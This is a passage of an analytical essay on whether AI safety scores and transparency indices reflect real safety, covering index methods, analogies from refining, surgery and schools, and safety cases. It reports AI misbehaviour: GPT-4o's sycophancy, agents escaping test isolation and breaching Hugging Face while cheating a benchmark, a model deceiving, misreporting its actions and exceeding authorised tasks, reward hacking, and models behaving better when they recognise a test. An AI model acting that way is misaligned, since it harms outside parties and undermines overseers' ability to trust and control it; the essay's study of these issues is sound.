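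The researchers changed their method between editions. In 2023 they searched for public information about ten companies. The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), used the same indicators but relied on reports written by the developers, which could include information they had never published. Fourteen of the 19 developers the researchers contacted wrote one. The third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Only seven of the 23 companies contacted wrote reports, so the researchers wrote reports on six others themselves.

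The table shows the six companies that appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

In one passage, Wan and colleagues give 2025 scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but their published average fits only the higher scores of 46 and 31.

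### What companies disclosed in 2024

The average rose by 21 points between the first two editions. Developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score, or roughly two thirds of the rise. Without these disclosures, the 2024 average would have been about 44. The rest of the rise came from changes such as a different set of developers and reports that pointed to public information the researchers might have missed.

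Some of the new information was substantial. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 graphics processors for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of energy. AI21 Labs published its first model card, which describes the properties and limits of its Jurassic-2 model. OpenAI's only change was to explain why it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text.

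Scores on data labour, which covers the people who write and label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more developers said they used no outside workers for this. Among the 11 developers that did not say this, the score was 36%. Scores on access to training data fell from 20% to 7%.

Developers also tended to satisfy the least demanding indicators on a subject. Of the 14 developers, 12 described their models' risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five had published an evaluation of unintentional harms such as bias, and only four an evaluation of deliberate misuse. Critics of scores would expect this pattern, but the Index may not have caused it, because describing a risk takes less work than measuring it whether or not anyone awards points.

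### Did the Index cause the change?

Developers disclosed some of this information in reports that the researchers had requested, so the Index clearly affected when and where the information appeared. It is harder to establish whether developers disclosed it because of a bad score.

In 2024, the eight developers that Bommasani and colleagues had scored before averaged only about one point more than the six they were scoring for the first time. If earlier public scoring had helped much, the gap should have been larger. Being asked for a report may have mattered more than an earlier poor score, or both groups may have responded to the same outside pressure. The comparison is weak because developers chose whether to take part, and Cohere and Inflection, which were scored in 2023, declined.

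An earlier study of face recognition found a clearer difference. In 2017, researchers showed that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii made far more errors on some demographic groups than on others. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that these companies had considerably reduced the gaps, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the 2017 study hadn't covered, still had large ones. The first three companies had apparently responded to being named. But the comparison covers only five companies, and the 2017 study had identified a specific fault that engineers could fix.

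Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights Index, which graded 26 technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression. The study drew on internal documents from Ranking Digital Rights and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. Some developers said they took part in the Transparency Index because their customers had asked about transparency. In those cases, the Index gave companies a way to respond to existing pressure.

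### What happened in 2025

The overall average fell from 58 to 41 in 2025, but much of the fall came from scoring different companies. For the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from about 55 to 49, and the indicators had become harder to satisfy. In 2024, a company could get a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

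The nine companies' scores also changed very differently, with IBM rising from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while Mistral fell from 55 to 18. The six companies in all three editions still averaged about seven points more in 2025 than in 2023, so the Index's return to its 2023 average doesn't mean those companies went back to their old practices.

Some companies did disclose less on the same subject:

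- **AI21 Labs** had said that it trained its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. It gave no figure for the new one, and it also stopped disclosing training compute, energy use and carbon emissions.
- **OpenAI** had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and described how it enforced its usage policies. In 2025 it didn't name a provider and said much less about enforcement.
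- **Meta** had published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of content the model should avoid. It published no technical report for Llama 4.

In most of these cases, the company had disclosed facts about one model but not about its successor. Companies decide what to disclose with each release, and competition or lawsuits may have made them less willing to disclose between releases. The points companies earned in 2024 were therefore poor evidence of a lasting policy.

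Wan and colleagues say that the Index also led some companies to disclose how they secure model weights, a result that critics of scores wouldn't expect because this security is hard to score. Earlier research found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House certain security measures had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. In the 2025 edition, eight of the 13 companies in the Index described their measures.

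Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to seek an excellent one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know about training data and risks before they build products on a model.

### The 2023 critique

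Lambert, Gyges and colleagues published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) in the month the Index was launched, on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly. They objected mainly that the Index rewarded paperwork. GPT-4 scored 48 even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model, while releasing a model's weights and training data earned only three points that were unavailable to closed models.

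Several of the critics had connections to BLOOM-Z, an open research model that scored 53. They recalculated its score as 85, partly because they thought the researchers had overlooked information in published papers. They also found more than ten indicators that made little sense for a free research model. For example, people can download BLOOM-Z and run it privately, so its developers can't know how many people it affects.

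They argued that the Index would become a "pay-to-win game", citing Goodhart's law. They said large companies could hire staff to write a document for each indicator without changing anything important, and small research groups couldn't afford to compete.

The Index's researchers replied in correspondence that open weights help a developer earn points on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without releasing its weights. The researchers also said that a developer could earn the points on user data by stating that it didn't store or sell any. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect a research project to deny things that nobody suspected it of doing.

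Later editions dealt with some of these problems. From 2024 onwards, developers could point to their own papers, and in 2025 a company had to have released an evaluation's code and prompts to claim that outsiders could reproduce it. Wan and colleagues attribute the 2025 changes to conversations with companies and experience with earlier editions, not to the critique.

The critics' prediction about large companies has mostly been wrong so far. The startups Writer and AI21 Labs finished far ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta in 2025. But effort does raise scores. Companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators after seeing their provisional results, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't.

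The second gap partly reflects which companies chose to write reports. Wan and colleagues looked separately at six indicators that require something public, such as open weights or terms of use, where writing a report should make little difference. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others 3.5. So the companies that wrote reports were somewhat more open even apart from the reports, but the gap was much smaller than in the overall scores.

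The prediction about empty paperwork is harder to judge, because a company can write for the test and disclose useful information in the same document. IBM copied the format of the researchers' example answers in nearly all of its report, as a company writing for the test would. But it also disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build, and it was the only company to release code for training and running its model.

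### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index has also made some facts about company practice public, because the Institute prints companies' survey answers in full. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind gave details through the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

Only five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition. A company that expects a poor grade may decide the survey isn't worth its time, and a low score then gives it even less reason to cooperate.

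Evidence that a grade changed how a company works is much weaker. Google DeepMind has expanded its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's framework now describes threats in more detail. But the Future of Life Institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Wan and colleagues point out that Google's addition of harmful manipulation matches a risk named in the EU's code of practice for AI companies. Regulation therefore explains these changes at least as well as the grades do.

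Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. The Institute criticised all four for this. The grades may have made breaking these commitments more embarrassing, but they didn't prevent it.

The Institute also gives each company advice, which could influence its priorities directly. It advises Anthropic to replace the qualitative thresholds in its safety framework with quantitative ones tied to risk. For example, a framework might require stronger safeguards once a model raises beginners' success rate on a set of laboratory tasks by 20 percentage points, rather than once it gives "significant" help with making a biological weapon.

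A number is harder for a company to reinterpret when a launch is due. But it also gives the company a reason to concentrate on the tasks being measured, and it can't cover a danger that nobody knows how to test for. The Institute published the advice in July 2026, so its effect isn't yet clear. In its other three recommendations, the Institute asks Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause, take prevention as seriously as detection, and strengthen its safeguards on military use. None of these requires a new measurement.

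### Where the research money goes

Funders have paid for benchmarks and also for research that is hard to score. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition awarded $250,000 for new safety benchmarks, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. One winner, AgentDojo, tests whether AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, spent far more. It invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents in November 2023 and awarded roughly $25 million. Most of this paid for tests of what agents can do. These tests can reveal dangers, but they don't show whether a model behaves safely.

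In 2025, the same funder offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, some theoretical and others involving experiments with clear results. That July, the UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project with £15 million, and the fund had grown to about £27 million by early 2026. It supports experiments on models as well as work in fields such as complexity theory and game theory. A proof in complexity theory can be checked for correctness, but no benchmark measures how much it improves safety.

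These figures don't suggest that funders pay only for work that produces a score. They also can't show the overall balance between the two kinds of work, because the programmes cover different years and some pay for both. The funders' published criteria concern the quality and importance of individual proposals, not how a model or company ranks on a summary score. A score could still affect funding indirectly, for example by making a risk look more or less urgent, but nobody has shown that a score led funders to move money from theory to benchmarks.

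### Research done by AI systems

Automation could shift effort towards measurable work even if no one publishes a summary score. If a computer can score the results, an AI system doing research can run an experiment, read the result and try again many times without waiting for a person.

Suppose a laboratory wants to reduce how often a model lies on a particular test. An AI researcher could try 500 training methods and keep the one that lowered the rate most. If the laboratory instead asked for 500 arguments about whether a future model could deceive every available test, an expert who spent an hour on each would need more than 12 working weeks to read them, and might still be unable to tell which argument was right.

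The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this difference in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). Empirical alignment research consists of experiments on AI systems, such as testing whether a training method makes a model more honest. Conceptual alignment research includes working out how a system might become dangerous, or whether a safety method would still work in situations that nobody can safely test. Carlsmith thinks empirical work is easier to automate because its results are easier to evaluate. Evaluating conceptual work depends more on whether experts find an argument convincing.

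The distinction isn't absolute, because an experiment can have a clear result and still tell researchers little about real danger, and people can check some conceptual arguments step by step. Carlsmith also expects automated empirical research to help with conceptual research, for instance by finding better ways to check whether an AI system's arguments are honest.

Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to look for disclosures by six companies. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on eight. It did best when facts were scattered across many web pages, and worse when it had to read a few technical documents closely. People still had to check its findings, because some only looked relevant. The agent ran on a 2025 model, so current systems may do better, but the example shows why faster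 searches still need expert judgement.

If automation makes scored experiments much cheaper, a laboratory could run more of them without cutting its conceptual research. Automation might also free experts to spend more time on conceptual questions. But the experiments still need computing power and people to interpret the results. If managers judge teams by the number of visible results, researchers whose work is hard to automate will look less and less productive.

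### Evidence from industry, medicine and schools

No one has run a controlled study of how safety scores affect AI companies. Other fields have had similar disputes for longer, and three cases from those fields show different ways a good number can mislead.

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180 in March 2005. The year before, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, the site had the lowest injury rate in its history, nearly one third of the average for the refining industry. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had relied too heavily on injury rates. These rates mostly reflected everyday accidents, such as falls, and gave little indication of whether ageing equipment might cause an explosion.

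The comparison fits AI models whose common mistakes are easy to count but whose worst failures are rare. A falling rate of mildly harmful answers, for example, wouldn't show whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack. But the panel's findings don't prove that counting injuries caused BP to neglect its equipment, since the company had also cut costs. The panel told BP to track signs of danger in the equipment itself, which supports improving indicators more than abandoning them.

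In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% in three years, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

*Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, concluded that report cards on surgeons' death rates had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. A surgeon can improve a published death rate by turning away the sickest patients, so the study covered all elderly heart attack patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, whether or not they had surgery. It compared changes in the two states with report cards to changes elsewhere. The group of patients who received surgery became roughly 4% to 5% healthier, as measured by their hospital costs in the previous year, and sicker patients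 had worse outcomes.

An AI developer can do something similar by making a model refuse difficult but legitimate questions, which lowers its rate of harmful answers but leaves people without the help they needed. The comparison is weaker for a fixed benchmark, because every model receives the same prompts and a developer can't remove the hard ones. The heart surgery figures also counted deaths, whereas most safety benchmarks count answers that might lead to harm.

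From 1996, Chicago held pupils back a year if they did badly on a test of reading and mathematics, and put schools with very low results on probation. Brian Jacob, in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), compared the results with earlier trends and with other large cities in the Midwest, and found that scores rose by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

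Jacob found no comparable improvement among younger pupils on a separate state exam that had no consequences for pupils or schools. Teachers also spent less effort on science and social studies, which didn't count, and placed more pupils in special education. The gains on the main test had some value because pupils tried harder and learned some skills, but many of those skills were specific to the test.

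Of the three cases, Chicago is the closest to the critics' claim that effort moves from unmeasured to measured work. It differs from AI safety scoring mainly in the stakes. A failing school could face probation, while an AI company with an F loses some reputation and can carry on as before. A school day also has a fixed number of hours, whereas an AI company can hire more safety researchers. The Chicago results are therefore a better guide to what might happen if governments or large customers required a minimum score than to what happens now.

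### What would settle the point

The most useful evidence would be private records of how companies divide staff time and computing power between kinds of safety work. An independent researcher could collect these under a confidentiality agreement and compare them before and after a new score appeared. If the work it measures grew while other safety work stayed the same, the score would have added effort, but if other work shrank by a similar amount, the score would have displaced that work, as critics claim.

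The 2025 changes to the Transparency Index allow a simpler test of whether scores affect what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues dropped many of the old indicators and added 55 new ones. Researchers could track what companies publish on both the dropped and the new subjects. If disclosure rose on the new subjects and fell on the dropped ones, the Index would probably be the cause. If it moved the same way on both, regulation, lawsuits or competition would be more likely causes.

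A publisher could go further and announce a randomly chosen half of its new indicators a year before the rest, while researchers recorded company practice on all of them from the start. Researchers could also keep a second safety test private and never publish its results, much like Chicago's state exam. A developer that improved on the published test but not on the private one would probably have learned the test. To study funders, researchers could compare grants before and after a score appeared, and ask rejected applicants whether they had changed their subject to get money.

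## Do good scores go with safe behaviour in use?

A model could do well on both published and private tests and still behave badly with real users. Researchers have rarely compared test results with behaviour after release, so much of the evidence comes from individual cases. In some of these, a model that had tested well later failed seriously. In another, bad results kept a model off the market.

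### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

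A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that the update went through:

- **Offline tests** used fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception, mainly to track its progress over time.
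- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it.
- **Expert testing** relied on experienced staff who talked to the model and judged whether it behaved as it should. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". Some testers said the model felt slightly off.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name the problem either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

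The user trial was probably misleading, because sycophancy would have raised the model's score. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it.

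Although a few testers were uneasy about the update, OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later described this as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch if qualitative warnings point to problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial for volunteers.

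This case is a strong example for critics of scores, because testers noticed something that the numbers didn't show. But "slightly off" is a vague warning, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel the same about updates that turn out well. Suppose, as an invented example, that they are uneasy about 30 of every 100 updates and that ten of those 30 have a serious fault. A company that blocked all 30 would stop ten bad updates and 20 good ones. The case supports better measurement as well as more trust in experts, because a test for sycophancy might have caught the fault before launch.

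### The AI Safety Index and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI and two rivals each got a C+ for Risk Assessment in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026. The institute put OpenAI ahead of the other two for its broader set of evaluations and its varied use of outside testers. The same month, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

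OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the breach began during internal tests of how well several models could hack. The agents got round the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to do this. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

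| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet and exchanging messages without permission |
| 3 June | The Future of Life Institute stops collecting evidence for the Index |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
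| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test, an extreme case of working toward a score in which the models themselves did the work. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents kept hacking after they had the answer they needed, because they had read that the scoring program would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the extra hacking did not raise their scores.

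Hugging Face was breached even though OpenAI ranked first in Risk Assessment, but this is weak evidence against the Index. OpenAI's C+ was not a strong endorsement, and the Institute had stopped collecting evidence more than a month before the breach. A later deadline might not have helped, because the late May warning was internal to OpenAI. The domain also grades how companies assess their current flagship models, but an unreleased model did most of the damage.

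Testing can also create the danger it is supposed to reveal. A company that never tested its models' hacking skills would deserve a lower grade in Risk Assessment, but it couldn't have had this accident.

The reviewers' written comments were more useful than the grade. They noted that outside testing at OpenAI "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the Institute advised the company to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. The comments didn't predict the breach exactly, since it happened during a test rather than in everyday work by OpenAI's staff, but they did identify a weakness in how OpenAI handled models before release. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

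A better response to what staff had already seen might have mattered more than better tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Few indicators in any scorecard would show whether a company's staff follow such rules at all hours, including at night.

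The breach is little guide to how ChatGPT behaves with customers, because OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its products. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. This is the company's own figure, and it covers one kind of misbehaviour in one setting. Testing a bare model can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger from the finished product, but testing only the product would miss a danger inside the laboratory.

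Anthropic, which ranked first overall, had a similar problem. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The top two companies had therefore both disclosed breaches within two weeks. If breaches occurred at two of the nine companies at random, the chance that those two would be the top two is 1 in 36.

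The breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI don't show that good grades make breaches more likely. Both companies have some of the most capable models and run demanding tests, and both disclosed what went wrong. A company with weaker models might have no agents able to break into anything, and one that kept poor records might never find out about a breach. Both would do well in a ranking by known breaches. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of good safety practice from the effects of capability and disclosure.

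### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Defenders of measurement have a good example of their own in OpenAI's decision, in September 2026, to abandon the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

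At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress. Seventeen months later, it stopped the launch of a flagship model over concerns about deception, despite the commercial cost. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes this as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

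The GPT-6.1 Astra case supports separate measurements more than a summary score. Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also become better at finishing complex tasks, and OpenAI finds it difficult to make an agent persistent without letting it exceed its authority. Suppose a score averaged three results, and persistence rose from 70 to 95 while staying in scope and honest reporting each fell from 90 to 80. The average would rise from 83 to 85, and a company that looked only at the average would have released a model that had become worse at staying in scope and reporting honestly.

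A test can stop a release even if it isn't accurate. OpenAI didn't publicly name the two evaluations, and because it withheld the model, nobody knows how the model would have behaved with customers. The company also had other reasons for caution. It was still dealing with the Hugging Face breach, and a week earlier it had announced a pause in training its top models on tasks that involve external tools.

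A test result can justify a pause in AI work, but managers decide how bad the result has to be. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after internal evaluations in August, OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its first Astra model. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic carried on with its own work that month, insisting that its safety measures were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

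Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November. In December, Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well) on Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica reports that it cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is encouraging, but it is another test result, and OpenAI shelved the earlier model over different faults.

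### Direct comparisons of tests and use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) comes closest to a proper check. It compares how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in real use. All six respected warnings more often in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly had the largest gaps, and an experiment suggests that these wrong guesses partly caused the gaps. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were in a test, the agents' performance didn't change significantly. Telling the agents the correct purpose raised their success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, because the researchers changed only what they told the agents about the test.

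The gap between test results and real use can change how the models rank, because it differs from model to model. The largest gap was 27.2 points wider than the smallest, so one model could trail another by more than 25 points in the test and still do better in real use. Six models are also too few to show whether the test generally ranks models correctly, since two unrelated rankings of six typically have a correlation of about 0.45, positive or negative.

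The opposite can also happen. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

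Fable 5.2 also did very well on an unfinished benchmark of such temptations, cheating about 10% of the time on average. Claude Opus 5.5 came next with about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with weaknesses in its scoring, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. Both models also scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's reward hacking scenarios. A buyer could therefore conclude from one test that Fable 5.2 is three times as honest as Opus 5.5, and from another that they are equal. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so it is a reason to run a larger study but doesn't establish how the model behaves in general use.

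A test that makes models look more dangerous than they are, as Hsu and Arnesen's did, can also do harm. A company with a strict minimum score might withhold a model that would have behaved acceptably, and its customers would keep using an older and possibly worse one.

### Records that would settle the question

Before each release, a developer could record how often it expects each kind of misbehaviour in real use. After the release, it could measure the same behaviour in a random sample of real sessions and publish both figures. Evidence would build up quickly if developers did this for updates as well as new models. For example, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of launching it in ChatGPT.

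The company could treat its expert testers the same way. Before seeing any test results, each tester would record the probability that an update had a serious fault. After a few dozen launches, the company could check whether the testers' unease had predicted problems that the tests missed, and how many good updates it would have blocked by acting on that unease.

If a developer releases only models that pass its tests, the released models will have similar scores, and even an accurate test will seem to predict little about behaviour in use. Developers could reduce this problem by running shelved models such as GPT-6.1 Astra on copies of real tasks, in a setting where their actions have no outside effect. The simulation would have to be convincing, or the models might treat it as another test.

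Severe incidents are too rare to be the main measure. Suppose that over several years the better-graded half of companies had four breaches and the other half had nine. If grades made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. Smaller failures, such as an agent exceeding its instructions, happen often enough to compare. To compare breaches, researchers would need a common definition, a duty to report, and the number of hours each company's agents had worked, so that companies weren't penalised for running more tests or being more honest.

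Outsiders will need access to private records to check whether good scores go with safe behaviour. In November 2026, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside OpenAI, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. With access to samples of real sessions, they could test whether OpenAI's scores predict how its models behave. Researchers would need similar access to OpenAI's competitors, including those with failing grades, to find out whether a ranking of companies predicts safe behaviour.

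## Expert judgement, investigations and safety cases in place of scores

Outsiders with access to a company's private records could examine the company instead of relying only on its scores. People who would do without summary scores want developers to write a safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Independent experts would look for flaws in the argument, and investigators would find out what happened after a serious failure. Readers would get reasons, which could cover security, staff behaviour and other things that no benchmark measures. But experts disagree, companies control most of the evidence, and a safety case does not guarantee safety, since 14 people died in an aircraft that had one.

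### How a safety case works

A safety case is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers did. A good case also lists its defeaters, which are reasons to think that the claim may be false or that the evidence doesn't support it.

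Suppose a hospital ward wants a language model to draft the letters that patients take home. A doctor will read and sign each one. The table shows a short, invented safety case for this use.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 2 in 1,000 signed letters will contain a serious medication error, the same rate as when the ward's doctors write the letters themselves. |
| Argument | An error reaches a patient only if the model makes it and the doctor then misses it. |
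| Evidence | The model made a serious error in 20 of 1,000 test letters. In a trial, doctors caught 95% of the errors that researchers had planted. |
| Defeater | The doctors knew about the trial, and may check less carefully after a few months. |

On this evidence, the model makes an error in 2% of letters and doctors miss 5% of those errors, so about 1 signed letter in 1,000 would contain an error, half the limit of 2 in 1,000. If the doctors' attention slipped and they caught only 80% of errors, the rate would rise to 4 in 1,000. The hospital could deal with this defeater by continuing to plant errors in letters, using software to remove any the doctor misses before the letter goes out. It would stop using the model if doctors caught fewer than 90% of errors, because the rate would then exceed the limit.

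Another defeater, which is harder to answer, is that the model's own errors may look more plausible than the planted ones, so doctors may miss more of them. To find out, the hospital would need to compare a sample of signed letters with the patients' records.

The hospital still relies on measurement, but each figure supports one step of an argument. A medical benchmark would help only to estimate the model's error rate. If the hospital later dropped the doctor's check to save time, the benchmark score would stay the same, while the rate of serious errors would rise to 20 in 1,000. The drawback of such a precise case is that it covers only one ward. Another hospital with busier doctors would have to make its own case, and neither case would show which of two models is safer in general.

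### Safety cases at OpenAI and Risk Reports at Anthropic

OpenAI turned to safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. They cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several recommendations would provide evidence for a safety case, including tamper-proof records of what agents did and thresholds that block a run when a model recognises too often that it is being tested. But OpenAI described safety cases only as "an aspirational north star". It said AI developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

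Seven weeks later, OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before release to customers. The argument in a safety case has to change as the model moves through these stages. During training, when OpenAI is less sure that a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, its alignment and the product's controls matter more.

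OpenAI still judges its own cases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In July, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the advisory group, since executives could otherwise ignore a good argument against a launch.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. Nobody can yet enforce this proposal.

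Anthropic publishes its arguments in Risk Reports. Its policy requires one every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has rules on what a report contains, what the company may redact and how outside reviewers take part. Each report divides danger into threat models, or descriptions of how serious harm could come about, and rates each one in words.

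Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers four threat models. According to rud.is' article about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and revised its earlier rating for that risk. Anthropic kept its rating for the automation of research at "low", but less confidently, because its best tests had become saturated.

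A benchmark average could have hidden all of this, whereas a written report can explain that a test's high scores no longer mean much. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi says he was wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. But the rating "low" has no fixed meaning, so two readers could accept it while imagining risks that differ a hundredfold.

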